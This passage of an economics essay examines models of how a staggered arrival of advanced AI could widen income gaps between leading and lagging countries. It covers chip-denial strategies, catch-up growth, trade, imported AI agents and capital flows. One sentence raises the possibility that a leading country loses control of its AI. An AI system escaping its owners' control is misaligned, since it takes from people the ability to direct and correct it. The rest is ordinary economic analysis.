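Sytsma also tested what a follower could achieve if it responded only once the leader was five times as rich per head. One response, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supplies it needs to expand. Another, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The percentages below are the share of runs in which each response kept the gap under 100-fold until year 20.

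| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one. Starting earlier helps, and in the explosion runs strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if it began early. The shorter article concludes that weak measures taken early work better than strong ones taken late, but without an explosion, a follower usually still succeeds if it waits for the fivefold gap and then acts forcefully.

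The contrast between the two columns partly reflects how strong Sytsma made the measures. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, while the explosion runs have values up to 0.5, so a run with a value of 0.3 would still explode. A treaty or sabotage that stopped the leader's automated research altogether would make λ₁ negative, but the model doesn't include a measure that strong. The column without an explosion is based on only about 80 runs.

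Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader can't do without. The United States and its allies can try it against China because they make the best chips and the machines that produce them. If the United States were the leader and China the follower, China would need a comparable hold over American supplies. Most countries have no such hold over a potential leader.

### Where the 50% comes from

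About half of all the runs end with a 100-fold gap, but this doesn't mean the chance of one is 50%. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five eighths of the runs have an intelligence explosion by assumption. All of those runs diverge, because λ₂ and λ₃ are always negative and, with the ranges chosen for the other terms, can't outweigh a positive λ₁. Most of the divergence in the results therefore follows from the assumed ranges.

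The results are more informative when split by whether λ₁ is positive. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a positive λ₁, and 1,942 of these, or 78%, reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, or about 5%. Readers can weight the two groups by their own odds. For example, giving a self-reinforcing lead one chance in five lowers the overall figure from about 50% to 20%. Even that isn't a real probability, since the ranges for β, ρ and several other terms are also guesses, but the drop shows how much the result depends on the odds assumed for a self-reinforcing lead.

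The lower end of the range comes from estimates of how fast research knowledge goes out of date, usually put at 15% a year. The upper end has no precedent, so Sytsma worked it out from forecasts of automated AI research. AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. If automation quadrupled this rate, a leader that was the only one to automate its research would gain an extra 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumed that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the extra speed would remain after others copied the leader, which gives about 0.5 a year.

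But this is the amount by which the logarithmic gap would grow each year, whereas λ₁ multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, with the leader's technology 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above 1, the model exaggerates how fast the gap grows. With λ₁ at 0.5, a leader whose technology starts 28% better would have technology about eight quadrillion times as good ten years later. The larger gaps therefore have no physical meaning, but this probably matters little for the count at the top of the range, because adding 0.5 a year would also produce a 100-fold gap in about nine years.

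The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates AI research, and each run keeps λ₁ constant for 20 years. If a follower automated its own research a year after the leader, the leader would lose much of its speed advantage over that follower. The explosion runs therefore apply better to a follower that never passes the threshold than to one that passes it late.

Sytsma acknowledges that catching up may get easier as the gap grows, since there is more to copy. Adding this to the model would make divergence less common and turn some unlimited gaps into very large but finite ones. The main model also assumes that AI can replace any worker perfectly. Sytsma drops this assumption in an appendix and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, though its timing would probably change.

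Other simplifications could push the result either way. The model has only two blocs, so a follower can't find allies and no third country can sell to both sides. Capital can flow between the blocs, but they don't otherwise trade. In reality, a follower might earn a good deal by supplying the leader, or might give up developing its own AI because the leader's is cheap. All output is a single good, so there is no equivalent of ASML, a company that makes something nobody else can. The income gap is also per head, while Davidson's argument depends on total output. If the leader had a tenth of the follower's population, a 100-fold gap in income per head would be only a tenfold gap in total output.

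The model also assumes that AI does what its owners want. A leader that lost control of its AI, or paused to make sure it wouldn't, might give up its head start. A follower with less capable AI might avoid the problem for a while, or face it once its own AI caught up.

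## How much would poor countries lose by a delay?

A country that passes the threshold late can lose a great deal even if it ends up growing as fast as the leader. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models this loss. It gives the mathematics behind the essay on catch-up growth from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder where Rafael Latham-Proença makes grants. In Davidson's and Sytsma's models, a lead can reinforce itself. Latham-Proença leaves that out and assumes that poor countries get the same boost as rich ones, but some years later.

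### From tasks to growth

The model treats production as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck, welding a joint or filing taxes. Machines do a fraction f of them, and people do the rest. If K is the stock of machines and L the number of workers, output is

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f).

Here K/f is the amount of machinery per automated task, and L/(1 − f) is the number of workers per human task. Doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^f. That adds 32% when machines do 40% of the tasks and 87% when they do 90%. As long as people still do some necessary tasks, a shortage of workers limits how much extra machines can add. At f = 1 machines do every task, so doubling them doubles output, including the output of new machines.

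Growth then depends on how much output people reinvest. Latham-Proença uses a growth rate of 18% a year for a fully automated economy. This figure comes from a simulation in which a dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, people invest 56% of output, and 10% of the machines wear out annually (0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.18). An investment rate of 56% is very high. If people invested 25% and only 5% of the machines wore out, a dollar of machines would have to produce 92 cents a year to give the same growth.

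The share f rises along an S-curve because machines keep getting cheaper and a firm automates a task once a machine does it for less than a worker. A few easy tasks switch first, then most of the economy, and the hardest tasks come last. In the central case, this takes 15 years and raises growth in the leading economies from 2% to 18%. Most of the acceleration comes late, since automating half of the tasks people do today brings growth to only 7.7%, and automating three quarters brings it to 12.1%. These in-between values come from a smooth curve that Latham-Proença drew between the two endpoints, because the production function alone doesn't determine them.

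### How a fixed lag becomes a growing gap

The poor country follows the same S-curve D years late. Coefficient Giving compares this to two Tour de France cyclists riding 30 seconds apart. At 36 km/h on the flat, they are 300 metres apart. When both speed up to 72 km/h on a descent, the same 30 seconds is 600 metres.

For incomes, let b(t) be the extra growth that AI brings in year t. Latham-Proença compares two paths for the same poor country, one with the boost on time (income y₀) and one with the boost D years late (income y_D):

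ln(y₀/y_D) = ∫ b(s) ds, from s = t − D to s = t.

If one path lags the other by D years, the logarithm of the ratio between them is the sum of the earlier path's annual boosts over the latest D years. While the boost is rising, each new year adds more than the year that drops out, so the gap widens. Once both paths have the full boost B, the ratio stays at e^(B×D). With a boost of 16 percentage points and a lag of 10 years, the ratio is e^1.6, or about 4.95.

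The table applies these equations to an average income of $4,200, which would grow by 2.5% a year without AI.

| Year | Growth without / with the lag | Income without the lag | Income with the lag | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% / 2.5% | $4,200 | $4,200 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.9% / 2.5% | $4,970 | $4,760 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 12.7% / 2.5% | $7,570 | $5,390 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 18.5% / 4.9% | $16,940 | $6,380 | 2.7 |
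| 20 | 18.5% / 12.7% | $42,730 | $9,720 | 4.4 |
| 25 | 18.5% / 18.5% | $107,750 | $21,750 | 5.0 |

With the lag, people in poor countries end up with about a fifth of the income they would have had if their countries had automated as fast as the United States. Their income is still five times what it was at the start, and nearly three times what it would be with no AI boost.

The ratio in the table also excludes the initial gap between rich and poor countries, which is large. A leader that was 20 times as rich as a poor country in year 0 would be about 87 times as rich in year 25.

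### Why a poor country would be late

In the model, the lag depends on how fast machines get cheaper and how much worse a deal they are in the poor country:

D = h × log₂(R),

where h is the number of years in which the cost of machines halves, and R is how many times higher the cost of a machine is, relative to labour, than in the leading economy. If machine costs halve every three years and the poor country's disadvantage is tenfold, the lag is 3 × log₂(10), or about 10 years.

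Low wages contribute to R. Coefficient Giving imagines a robot that replaces one worker and costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle the worker costs $65,000 a year, so the employer saves $15,000 by automating. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000. The robot becomes worth buying once its yearly cost falls to that of the worker, which is $65,000 in Seattle and $2,000 in Lilongwe. If the robot's cost halves every three years, Lilongwe reaches that point 15 years after Seattle.

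However, workers in poor countries often get less done in a year, so the wage gap exaggerates the difference. If five workers in Lilongwe did as much work as one in Seattle, the robot would compete with $10,000 of wages, and the lag would be eight years.

Machines are also harder to pay for in poor countries. Interest rates are higher, firms may not be able to get the dollars they need for imports, and a boom in the leading countries could attract capital and make borrowing even more expensive. Some chatbots are free, but running AI all day to do a firm's accounts is expensive enough that even American companies complain about the bill.

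Many machines are of little use without the factories, services and skills they depend on. A Chinese car plant that already has robots can easily add another, whereas a country without car plants would have to build one first. Poor countries often lack reliable electricity and widespread internet access too. Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Potential*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), report that 78% of firms in sub-Saharan Africa have routine power cuts, with average losses of 8.4% of annual sales. In 2024, 38% of Africans used the internet, compared with 68% of people worldwide. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists shortages of data, skills and good management.

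The last reason for delay is the kind of work people do. AI has so far been much better at desk work than at physical work, and desk work makes up more of a rich economy. Schindler and colleagues estimate that 77% of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa have low exposure to AI, compared with about 45% in Europe. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) finds that, of the tasks existing technology could take over, AI plays a material part in about 35% in the poorest countries and over 70% in the richest. In low-income countries, more than half of these tasks call for ordinary rule-based software instead. Latham-Proença's formula omits this reason because it assumes that every country has the same mix of tasks.

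Nobody has measured R for a whole economy, so the ten-year lag is a judgement. Latham-Proença starts from Comin and Mestieri's data on the internet, personal computers and mobile phones, which reached the slowest tenth of countries six to eight years after the fastest tenth, and adds a few years because poor countries use new technology less once they have it. Latham-Proença also takes lags of 15 and 20 years seriously.

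The gap in chatbot use between rich and poor countries is still widening. Microsoft estimates, reported in The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), that 27.5% of working-age people in developed countries used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in developing countries. The gap had grown by 1.5 percentage points since the second half of 2025.

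### What a year is worth

In the central case, a ten-year lag costs low- and middle-income countries $1.25 quadrillion over 25 years, with future income discounted at 4% a year. That is more than eleven times the world's current annual output of about $110 trillion. The estimate covers 5.4 billion people and excludes China, which Latham-Proença counts among the leaders.

Cutting the adoption lag from ten years to nine is worth $42.6 trillion in total over the 25 years. The full loss averages $125 trillion per year of lag, so further cuts would be worth more than the first.

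Coefficient Giving also converts income into lives. It assigns 500 of its units to raising one person's income by 1% for one year, and 3.3 million to saving a life. At those values, the ten-year lag is equivalent to 1.86 billion deaths, and adopting one year sooner is equivalent to saving 115 million lives. This method values a 1% raise equally for poor and rich people, and someone who weighs income against health differently would get a different total from the same incomes.

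The lag and the growth rate sit together in an exponent, so moderate changes to both have a huge combined effect. These are the ratios at which the gap stops widening, from the formula e^(B×D):

| Growth at full automation | 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 18% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 30% | 4.1 | 16 | 270 |

The length of the takeoff doesn't affect these final ratios, but a shorter takeoff brings the loss sooner. Within the same 25 years, the loss is equivalent to 2.7 billion lives if the takeoff lasts 5 years and 0.7 billion if it lasts 30.

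The lag and the takeoff both get shorter when machine costs fall faster, so a very fast takeoff doesn't fit well with a very long lag. If costs halved every year and a half instead of every three years, the lag would shrink to five years and the takeoff to seven and a half, and the final ratio would be 2.2 instead of 5. In this model, a faster fall in machine costs therefore helps the followers, provided that growth at full automation stays the same.

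### Would growth really reach 18%?

Most economists don't expect growth that fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast for American growth in 2050 was 2.5%, or 3.5% if AI progressed rapidly, with an 80% chance of falling between 1% and 7%. If AI raised growth from the model's 2% to 3.5%, a ten-year lag would leave poor countries 14% poorer than they would have been without it, instead of 80%. At 7% growth, they would be 39% poorer. An economic model from RAND, in which AI agents add 3.8 percentage points to growth, implies a loss of about a third.

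Coefficient Giving replies that the forecasters do not assume full automation, and that people who expected a lot from AI have had a better record over the past five years than people who didn't. Neither reply is fully convincing. The better record is for predicting what AI can do, and the economists in the survey also expected large advances in AI's capabilities. In their rapid scenario, robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people by 2030. The economists still forecast 3.5% growth in that scenario, partly because earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity and power plants and factories take years to build.

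The deeper disagreement is about bottlenecks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses a paper by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who treat the tasks machines can't do as weak links that hold back everything else. In their paper, output is only 4% higher by 2040. Bottlenecks matter less in Latham-Proença's formula. If machines do half of all tasks and the stock of machines grows a hundredfold, the formula gives ten times the output. If more of one task made up only half as well for less of another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of 1), output could at most double, however many machines there were, because people would still be doing the other half of the tasks.

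At full automation there are no such weak links, and standard economic models produce very fast growth much more easily. Cunningham (2026) puts 100 million human-equivalent AIs into a standard growth model, lets their number double every year, and finds that the economy is soon roughly doubling every year too. Epoch AI added three obstacles to its simulations: developers who invest too little because others share the benefits, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who can't move to the tasks that remain. Growth still exploded around the point of full automation. The 18% is therefore plausible for an economy that needs almost no human work, and Latham-Proença notes that automated research could push growth higher. But we can't learn from these models whether any country will get that close to full automation within 15 years.

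Near-term estimates for poor countries are far smaller than Latham-Proença's. In an IMF study, Schindler and colleagues calculate that AI would add 0.4% to sub-Saharan Africa's output over ten years under current conditions and about 4% if adoption were high. Slow adoption would therefore cost roughly 3.6% of output after a decade. In Latham-Proença's central case, income after ten years could be 40% higher with the boost than without it. The two results don't conflict, because the IMF estimates describe today's AI in today's economies, where it has little use in most jobs, while Latham-Proença models machines that can do everything.

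### Robots and unfinished curves

The fivefold gap depends on machines that can do physical work, from cooking to construction. If AI automated only desk work, f would level off early. Capping it at half the remaining human tasks lowers the final ratio from 5 to 1.8. Poor countries might also gain something, since their many young workers could specialise in physical goods for export. Coefficient Giving concedes that its main point would then matter much less. The assumption about physical work is probably the weakest part of the case for a fivefold gap, because a chatbot in Lilongwe is already almost as good as one in Seattle, and only the expensive machines arrive late.

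Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, raised the opposite objection in comments on a draft of the essay. In Andersen's view, the usual outcome for followers has been "non-catch-up", as it was for Mali, and large parts of the world still haven't finished adopting electricity. The countries that did catch up mostly started with low-wage export work, which AI may take over. Latham-Proença agreed that assuming every country completes the curve is probably too optimistic.

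A poor country loses more if its automation stops partway than if it finishes late. Suppose the poor country never automates more than half of its remaining human tasks while the leader automates all of them. The poor country's boost is then 5.7 percentage points instead of 16, and its income falls further behind every year, with the gap doubling in under seven years. Latham-Proença says that adding this to the model would strengthen the essay's main point. It would raise the loss, but it would also weaken the case for concentrating on speed, because a country stuck at half would gain more from whatever lets it automate more, such as reliable power, than from starting a year sooner.

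AI itself might also shorten the lag. A Nigerian firm that has too few engineers to run a chemical plant might be able to run one with AI's help. In its *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the World Bank puts its hopes in "small AI", cheap tools that give farmers, teachers and nurses expert advice by text message or voice call, even where power and internet access are poor. According to IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026), the report estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7% in rich ones. Only 4.5% of jobs in developing economies are at risk of automation, against 14.2% in rich ones.

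Latham-Proença hopes for such a shortcut but doubts that it can outweigh low wages, costly finance and a lack of electricity. The two views could both be right. A farmer who gets a better weather forecast grows more maize, but a person still does the farming, so f hardly changes. Small AI could spread across Africa within a few years and make many people better off, but the growth from machines building machines could still arrive ten years late.

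The lag could also shrink if unions and regulators in rich countries blocked automation while poorer countries allowed it. Coefficient Giving thinks competition between the United States, China and Europe will prevent this, and that even if it happened, the Gulf states or Russia would be better placed to benefit than the poorest countries.

### Four futures after the takeoff

Even a large gap might not matter much if it were brief. We can't use the model to tell how long the gap would last, because nothing in it would close the gap after year 25. Latham-Proença describes four ways the situation could develop after that.

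In the plateau, every country keeps growing at the same high rate, so the ratio stays at about five and the countries that were late never catch up.

In the fade, the boost is temporary, and the delay helps the follower for a while because its boost ends later. If a country that got the boost on time lost it in year 25, one that got it ten years late would keep it until year 35. The ratio would fall to 2.2 by year 30 and to 1 by year 35.

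In the singularity, which here means that the boost keeps growing, the gap grows without limit. The early lead could then matter more than in any other case, because whoever is ahead might permanently decide who holds power. It could also stop mattering, if everyone had so much that income differences no longer affected how people lived. Latham-Proença finds this future too hard to think about and doesn't choose between the two possibilities.

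In the convergence scenario, growth stays high and poor countries grow faster than the leaders. This would require growth after the takeoff to come mainly from ideas that anyone can copy for free, rather than from machines, which have to be bought from their owners and shipped. Convergence could also be slow. If a delay left a country with a fifth of the income it would otherwise have had, it would need 32 years to catch up, even if it grew five percentage points a year faster than it would have without the delay.

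The gap therefore closes in the fade and the convergence, lasts in the plateau, and could become decisive or irrelevant in a singularity. The convergence is the only future in which Latham-Proença accepts the objection that the gap is just a blip. There, a country sure of catching up quickly would gain more from AI arriving sooner than from a shorter lag. But the $1.25 quadrillion covers only the first 25 years, so it is the same in all four futures. Even if the country caught up later, someone in Lilongwe would still have lived those years on a fifth or a half of the income they could have had.

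## What would the two kinds of economy trade, and who would earn from it?

A country that has not yet taken off can trade with countries that have. By then, machines in the leading country might make everything faster and better than people in the follower do. Both countries can still gain from trade, according to the economist David Ricardo's 1817 theory of comparative advantage. Each makes more of the goods for which it gives up less of other goods than its trading partner would, and buys the rest.

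### Shirts and software

Suppose the leader's workers are machines, the follower's are people, and both countries make only software and shirts. Any worker can spend the day making either good.

| Worker | Software per day | Shirts per day | Software given up per shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine in the leader | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person in the follower | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

Suppose a shirt sells for one unit of software. If the leader moves one machine from shirts to software, it loses 50 shirts and gains 100 units of software. It can then buy 50 shirts from the follower for 50 units and keep the other 50. To sew those shirts, the follower moves five people out of software, so it gives up 5 units and receives 50. Both countries gain, as they would at any price between 0.1 and 2 units of software per shirt.

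But this only compares trade with no trade, and the follower can still earn less from trade next year than this year. At a price of 1 unit of software per shirt, a day's sewing buys 10 units. If the machines improve until they sew 500 shirts a day, the leader gives up only 0.2 units of software to sew a shirt itself, so it won't trade more than that for one. The follower's daily wage then buys at most 2 units. That is still more than the 1 unit a person could write in a day without trade, but it is a pay cut of at least 80%. Once the machines sew 1,000 shirts a day, the two countries have no reason to trade these goods.

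The follower's share of world income can also shrink while it gains from trade. Suppose the two economies start out equal, and the leader's machines double in number every year but get no better at sewing. After ten years, the follower's share has fallen from half to about 0.1%. A richer leader might pay more for shirts, but never more than 2, because above that price it would sew its own. The follower's share therefore could not exceed 0.2%.

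Ricardo also assumed that workers stay in their own country, but a leader can ship its machines. If a factory owner in the follower can rent a machine that replaces five people for $10 a day, nobody there will pay a person more than $2 a day for the same work. The follower may still gain overall, but the gain goes to people who own land, factories or machines.

People may lose work to AI even where they have a comparative advantage. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that a firm can save money by giving AI a step at which a person has the comparative advantage, if AI also does the neighbouring steps. The result concerns work inside a firm, but outsourced work often consists of such steps. For example, an insurer that automates the rest of a claim may stop paying workers in Manila to process one form.

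### When the world needs less labour

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show how automation can make a whole country poorer. In their model, a developing country exports goods made by unskilled labour, and the rest of the world combines them with capital:

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α).

Y is world output, K is capital, L is labour, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. The price of the country's exports equals what one more unit of labour adds to world output, (1 − α)Y/L. Automation raises α. If α rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the world has two units of capital per unit of labour, world output rises by 7%, but the export price falls by 11%, and so does the income of a country that sells only labour.

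The result depends on how much capital there is. With more than about five units of capital per unit of labour, a small rise in α would raise the export price, because the growth in output would outweigh labour's smaller share. Capital also becomes more profitable after automation, so people build more of it. In a model with only capital and labour, this eventually leaves workers better off. Korinek and Stiglitz find that wages can stay lower permanently if production also needs a resource that people can't make more of, such as land or minerals, because the resource's owners may take the gains.

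Owning natural resources may not protect a country either. If AI helps the world use less oil, then by the same reasoning, oil exporters would become poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz expect some countries, such as China, to gain because those countries no longer depend on selling cheap labour.

### Factories in Germany

The leader's AI could also be an input to goods that other countries make, as in Davidson's example of German factories that build robots under the direction of American AI. Some followers would be better off doing this than sewing shirts for the leader. Forethought expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the US, even if the US has a big lead in AI, and expects the new industry to keep growing where it started.

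This works for Germany because it already has the factories, while Malawi has few to offer. Germany's share could shrink too, if robots multiply faster somewhere with cheaper power or quicker permits. If the number of robots doubles every ten months in Texas and every twelve in Bavaria, the ratio of Texan to Bavarian robots quadruples in ten years.

Having industry on German soil also doesn't guarantee that Germans earn the income from it. Suppose a factory earns $100 million a year, could earn $300 million with AI in charge, and would cost the AI company $10 million a year to serve. A single seller could charge almost $200 million, leaving the factory hardly better off. Several equally good sellers would undercut one another until the price was close to $10 million, and the factory would keep about $190 million of the gain. Davidson therefore thinks German companies might get most of the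 gains if American AI companies compete, but only a small share if there is just one seller. Even if AI companies compete, the factory's extra profit might not last, because robots would build rival factories and customers would get lower prices.

Several companies sell AI today, but most are American. In *AI-as-a-Service*, a report for an organisation that monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, Quach and Huang (2026) estimate that American platforms receive roughly 70 to 96% of chatbot traffic in most of the region's economies outside China. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude compete for those customers. If the US government decided which foreigners could buy from them, and on what terms, the buyers might in effect face a single seller.

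A single seller of AI can take the profit and also harm the importing country's economy. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that imports AI from a monopolist. In the model, charges for each use raise the price of what firms sell, and a fixed fee for access keeps new firms from starting up. If the government caps one, the monopolist raises the other.

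Some workers can lose twice, first when cheap AI pushes them into worse-paid jobs, and again if the seller later raises its charges. Firms that have automated may still find AI cheaper than people, so they raise their own prices and don't rehire anyone. The displaced workers then have to pay those higher prices out of a smaller wage.

### Paying for imported agents

An accounting firm in São Paulo might replace an employee with a foreign AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. The firm's customers are still Brazilian, but part of what they pay now goes abroad, and Brazil has to export something to earn the money. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, works out how much more a country would have to produce. The price of an agent in this model is

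P = ζC + (1 − ζ)c,

where C is what a person costs for the same work, c is what the agent costs its supplier, and ζ is the share of the saving that the supplier keeps. If a person costs $20 and the agent $2, the price is $2 when ζ is 0 and $11 when ζ is 0.5.

The main results assume that wages have already fallen as low as people will accept, so some of the people replaced by agents stop working. The accounting firm saves the wage of the employee it replaces, but the country loses that income unless the employee finds other work. Under this assumption, handing more local services to foreign agents always lowers national income if agent costs stay the same. Exporters are different because cheaper production lets them sell more abroad and earn the money to pay for their agents.

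For a country that starts with no agents, output of tradable goods and services (those it could sell abroad) has to grow by the factor

H = (1 + (γₙ/γₜ)βₙmₙ) / (1 − βₜmₜ)

to keep national income from falling. Here γₙ and γₜ are the shares of household spending that go to local services and to tradables, β is the share of a sector's revenue that pays for tasks, and m is the share of those tasks that agents do. Levy Yeyati takes γ and β from national accounts for 2014. The table applies the model's equations to a case in which agents take over half of the tasks in both sectors.

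| | Brazil | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in tradable output needed to keep national income | 75% | 35% |
| Agent price at which output grows that much (person = 100) | 45 | 10 |
| Fall in paid hours at that price | 21% | 29% |
| Highest agent price at which consumption doesn't fall | 51 | 30 |

Mexico needs less growth, but its output responds so weakly to lower costs that agents would have to be extremely cheap to produce that growth. When agents are priced between 10 and 30, Mexicans earn less but can buy more, because cheaper agents lower the price of local services. However, the weak response comes from a rough accounting measure. When Levy Yeyati replaces that measure with estimates from American factories, Mexico gains in many more cases.

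Cheaper AI may not help a country much if the supplier keeps the saving. At the Brazilian starting point, if the supplier keeps more than about 15% of the saving, using more agents in local services lowers the value of what the country produces, measured at constant prices and after subtracting imported agents. This holds even if agents cost almost nothing to run. In tradables, the supplier's share has to exceed about 66%. Nobody has measured the actual shares. If wages could still fall and everyone kept working, cheaper ways of doing tasks would raise production instead.

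Export prices would fall if many countries used agents to expand the same exports, as they do in Korinek and Stiglitz's model. A 25% drop would raise Brazil's required growth from 75% to 133%.

Agents can also become more expensive once people forget how to do the work. In the earlier example, if lost skills raised the cost of the human alternative from $20 to $30, a supplier with ζ at 0.5 could charge $16 instead of $11. A rival supplier would limit the increase if customers could switch easily.

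### Where savings go

If a machine in the leading country returns 20% a year, savers elsewhere will want to own one. A power company in Kenya that can pay only 12% may then find no lenders, even though its new plant would have been worth building at the old interest rate. Latham-Proença gives this as one reason for a lag.

Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, model this for two regions, one of them 15 times as rich per head as the other. "Robots" in their paper covers AI as well as physical machines. Robots save more where wages are high, so the rich region uses more of them:

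robots per worker (rich) / robots per worker (poor) = (wage (rich) / wage (poor))^σ.

The exponent σ measures how easily robots replace people. If wages are ten times as high in the rich region as in the poor one, the rich region has ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1 and a thousand times as many when σ is 3.

Alonso and colleagues then double the productivity of robots everywhere. With σ at 3, output per head in the rich region eventually rises by about 39%. The poor region gains less in the long run. Its output falls at first because its savings flow abroad to pay for robots and other capital in the rich region. Wages drop in both regions, further and for longer in the poor one. Doubling robot productivity is a small change compared with a singularity, so these results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

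A poor country could stop its savings from leaving. In the model, this protects it from most of the initial fall, but the country also gives up almost all of the long-run gain in consumption, which comes from owning some of the robots abroad.

A later IMF model supports the same conclusion. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026), countries that adopt AI late grow more slowly at first because capital becomes more expensive, and better education and other reforms bring adoption forward. Borrowing to pay for AI can raise a country's cost of capital further. In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), firms have to import AI again in every period, and lenders charge the country higher interest rates as its foreign debt grows.

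Politics may keep some savings at home. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) notes that cross-border investment increasingly follows political alliances. A poor country outside the leader's alliance might lose less capital to the boom, but it would also struggle to attract the investment it needs to use AI.

### The closing of the export route

Japan, South Korea and China grew rich partly by selling goods made by low-wage workers. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that this route, open for about half a century, may be closing.

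A robot can destroy export jobs in Malawi before it is worth buying there. In the earlier comparison of Seattle and Lilongwe, five workers at $2,000 a year do as much as one robot. If shipping their output to America costs another $2,000, a Seattle factory becomes cheaper once its robot costs less than $12,000 a year. A Lilongwe factory would switch to the same robot at $10,000. But if unreliable power and high interest rates double the cost of running a robot in Malawi, the Seattle price has to fall to $5,000 first. With costs halving every three years, Malawi would get robots almost four years after losing the export jobs.

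Office work for foreign clients once looked like a substitute for factory exports, but it is more exposed to current AI than factory work is. Quach and Huang report that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes call centres, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, around 20% more than in 2022, so AI has not yet caused a collapse there. But by 2024, new job postings had fallen to less than half of their 2022 peak. The industry association has also cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, and the low end of that range is below the 2025 level.

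These figures are compatible with AI making each worker more productive while demand for the work keeps rising. Murugan and colleagues cite a study of a large call centre where AI helped staff resolve 15% more problems per hour. The centre would need 13% fewer people if the number of calls stayed the same, but 4% more if calls rose by 20%. Jobs would disappear much faster if AI could handle most calls alone.

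Evidence from outside the Philippines also suggests a limited effect so far. One study that Quach and Huang cite found that job postings in the occupations most vulnerable to AI fell by 5.8% relative to others in high-income countries, and by less elsewhere. On freelance platforms, workers in exposed occupations had about 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after ChatGPT appeared, though demand for writing and translation fell by 20 to 50% relative to trend. American firms that had relied most on online contractors cut their spending on them, spent a small fraction of the savings on AI, and kept the rest.

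The first jobs AI replaces may also be the ones that lead to better jobs. Quach and Huang warn that people learn judgement and project management by starting with routine work. If AI does that work, the Philippines could have fewer experienced people when it tries to move into more complex services.

### Owning part of the leader

A country that can't earn much by working for the leader might still earn something by owning shares in the leader's companies. Suppose someone with an income of $4,200 a year invests 5% of it, or $210, in these shares every year and reinvests an annual return of 15%. After 20 years, the investment is worth about $21,500 and brings in $3,200 a year, more than three quarters of the original income. In Alonso and colleagues' model, the poor region likewise receives income from abroad in the long run, which pays for the amount it consumes beyond what it produces.

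This requires the leader to let foreigners invest and to keep paying them. The investors also need money to save, and few people in a poor country have any. Alonso and colleagues find that wages make up a much smaller share of the poor region's national income once its investments abroad pay well, so inequality there might rise. A public fund that held shares for everyone could spread the income, but a government would have to build it up before the boom, with money it could otherwise spend on schools or power stations.

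American companies could also buy the German factories, a possibility that Davidson leaves open. Robots would still multiply in Germany, but the profits would go to American shareholders. Germany would keep the wages, the rent on its land and whatever it could tax.

How much a tax on imported AI takes from the foreign seller depends on competition. In Levy Yeyati's model, a tax at rate t changes the supplier's price to

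P = ζC/(1 + t) + (1 − ζ)c,

and the buyer pays P plus the tax. With a person at $20, an agent at $2, ζ at 0.5 and a 25% tax, the supplier's price falls from $11 to $9. The buyer pays $11.25, only 25 cents more than before, and the government collects $2.25, almost all of it from the supplier's profit. If competition has already pushed the price down to $2, the buyer pays the entire tax. Such a tax therefore works best against a powerful seller, as long as the seller doesn't respond by leaving.

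A tax on the machines themselves is easier to avoid. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) points out that production could move more easily between countries once it needs few workers, so taxing AI might drive it to countries with lower taxes. Korinek and Stiglitz propose a global minimum tax on capital, and rules that let each government tax digital companies on the business they do in its country, wherever they are based.

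Taxing AI purchases would raise little in countries that buy little of it. Quach and Huang estimate that 13 Asian economies, including Japan and South Korea, paid OpenAI at most $4.1 billion in 2025. A 25% tax on that would have raised about $1 billion in total. The poorest countries would need a share of what the leader's government collects, and Korinek and Stiglitz note that no global system exists for such transfers.

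## Would a staggered arrival end in war, domination or agreement?

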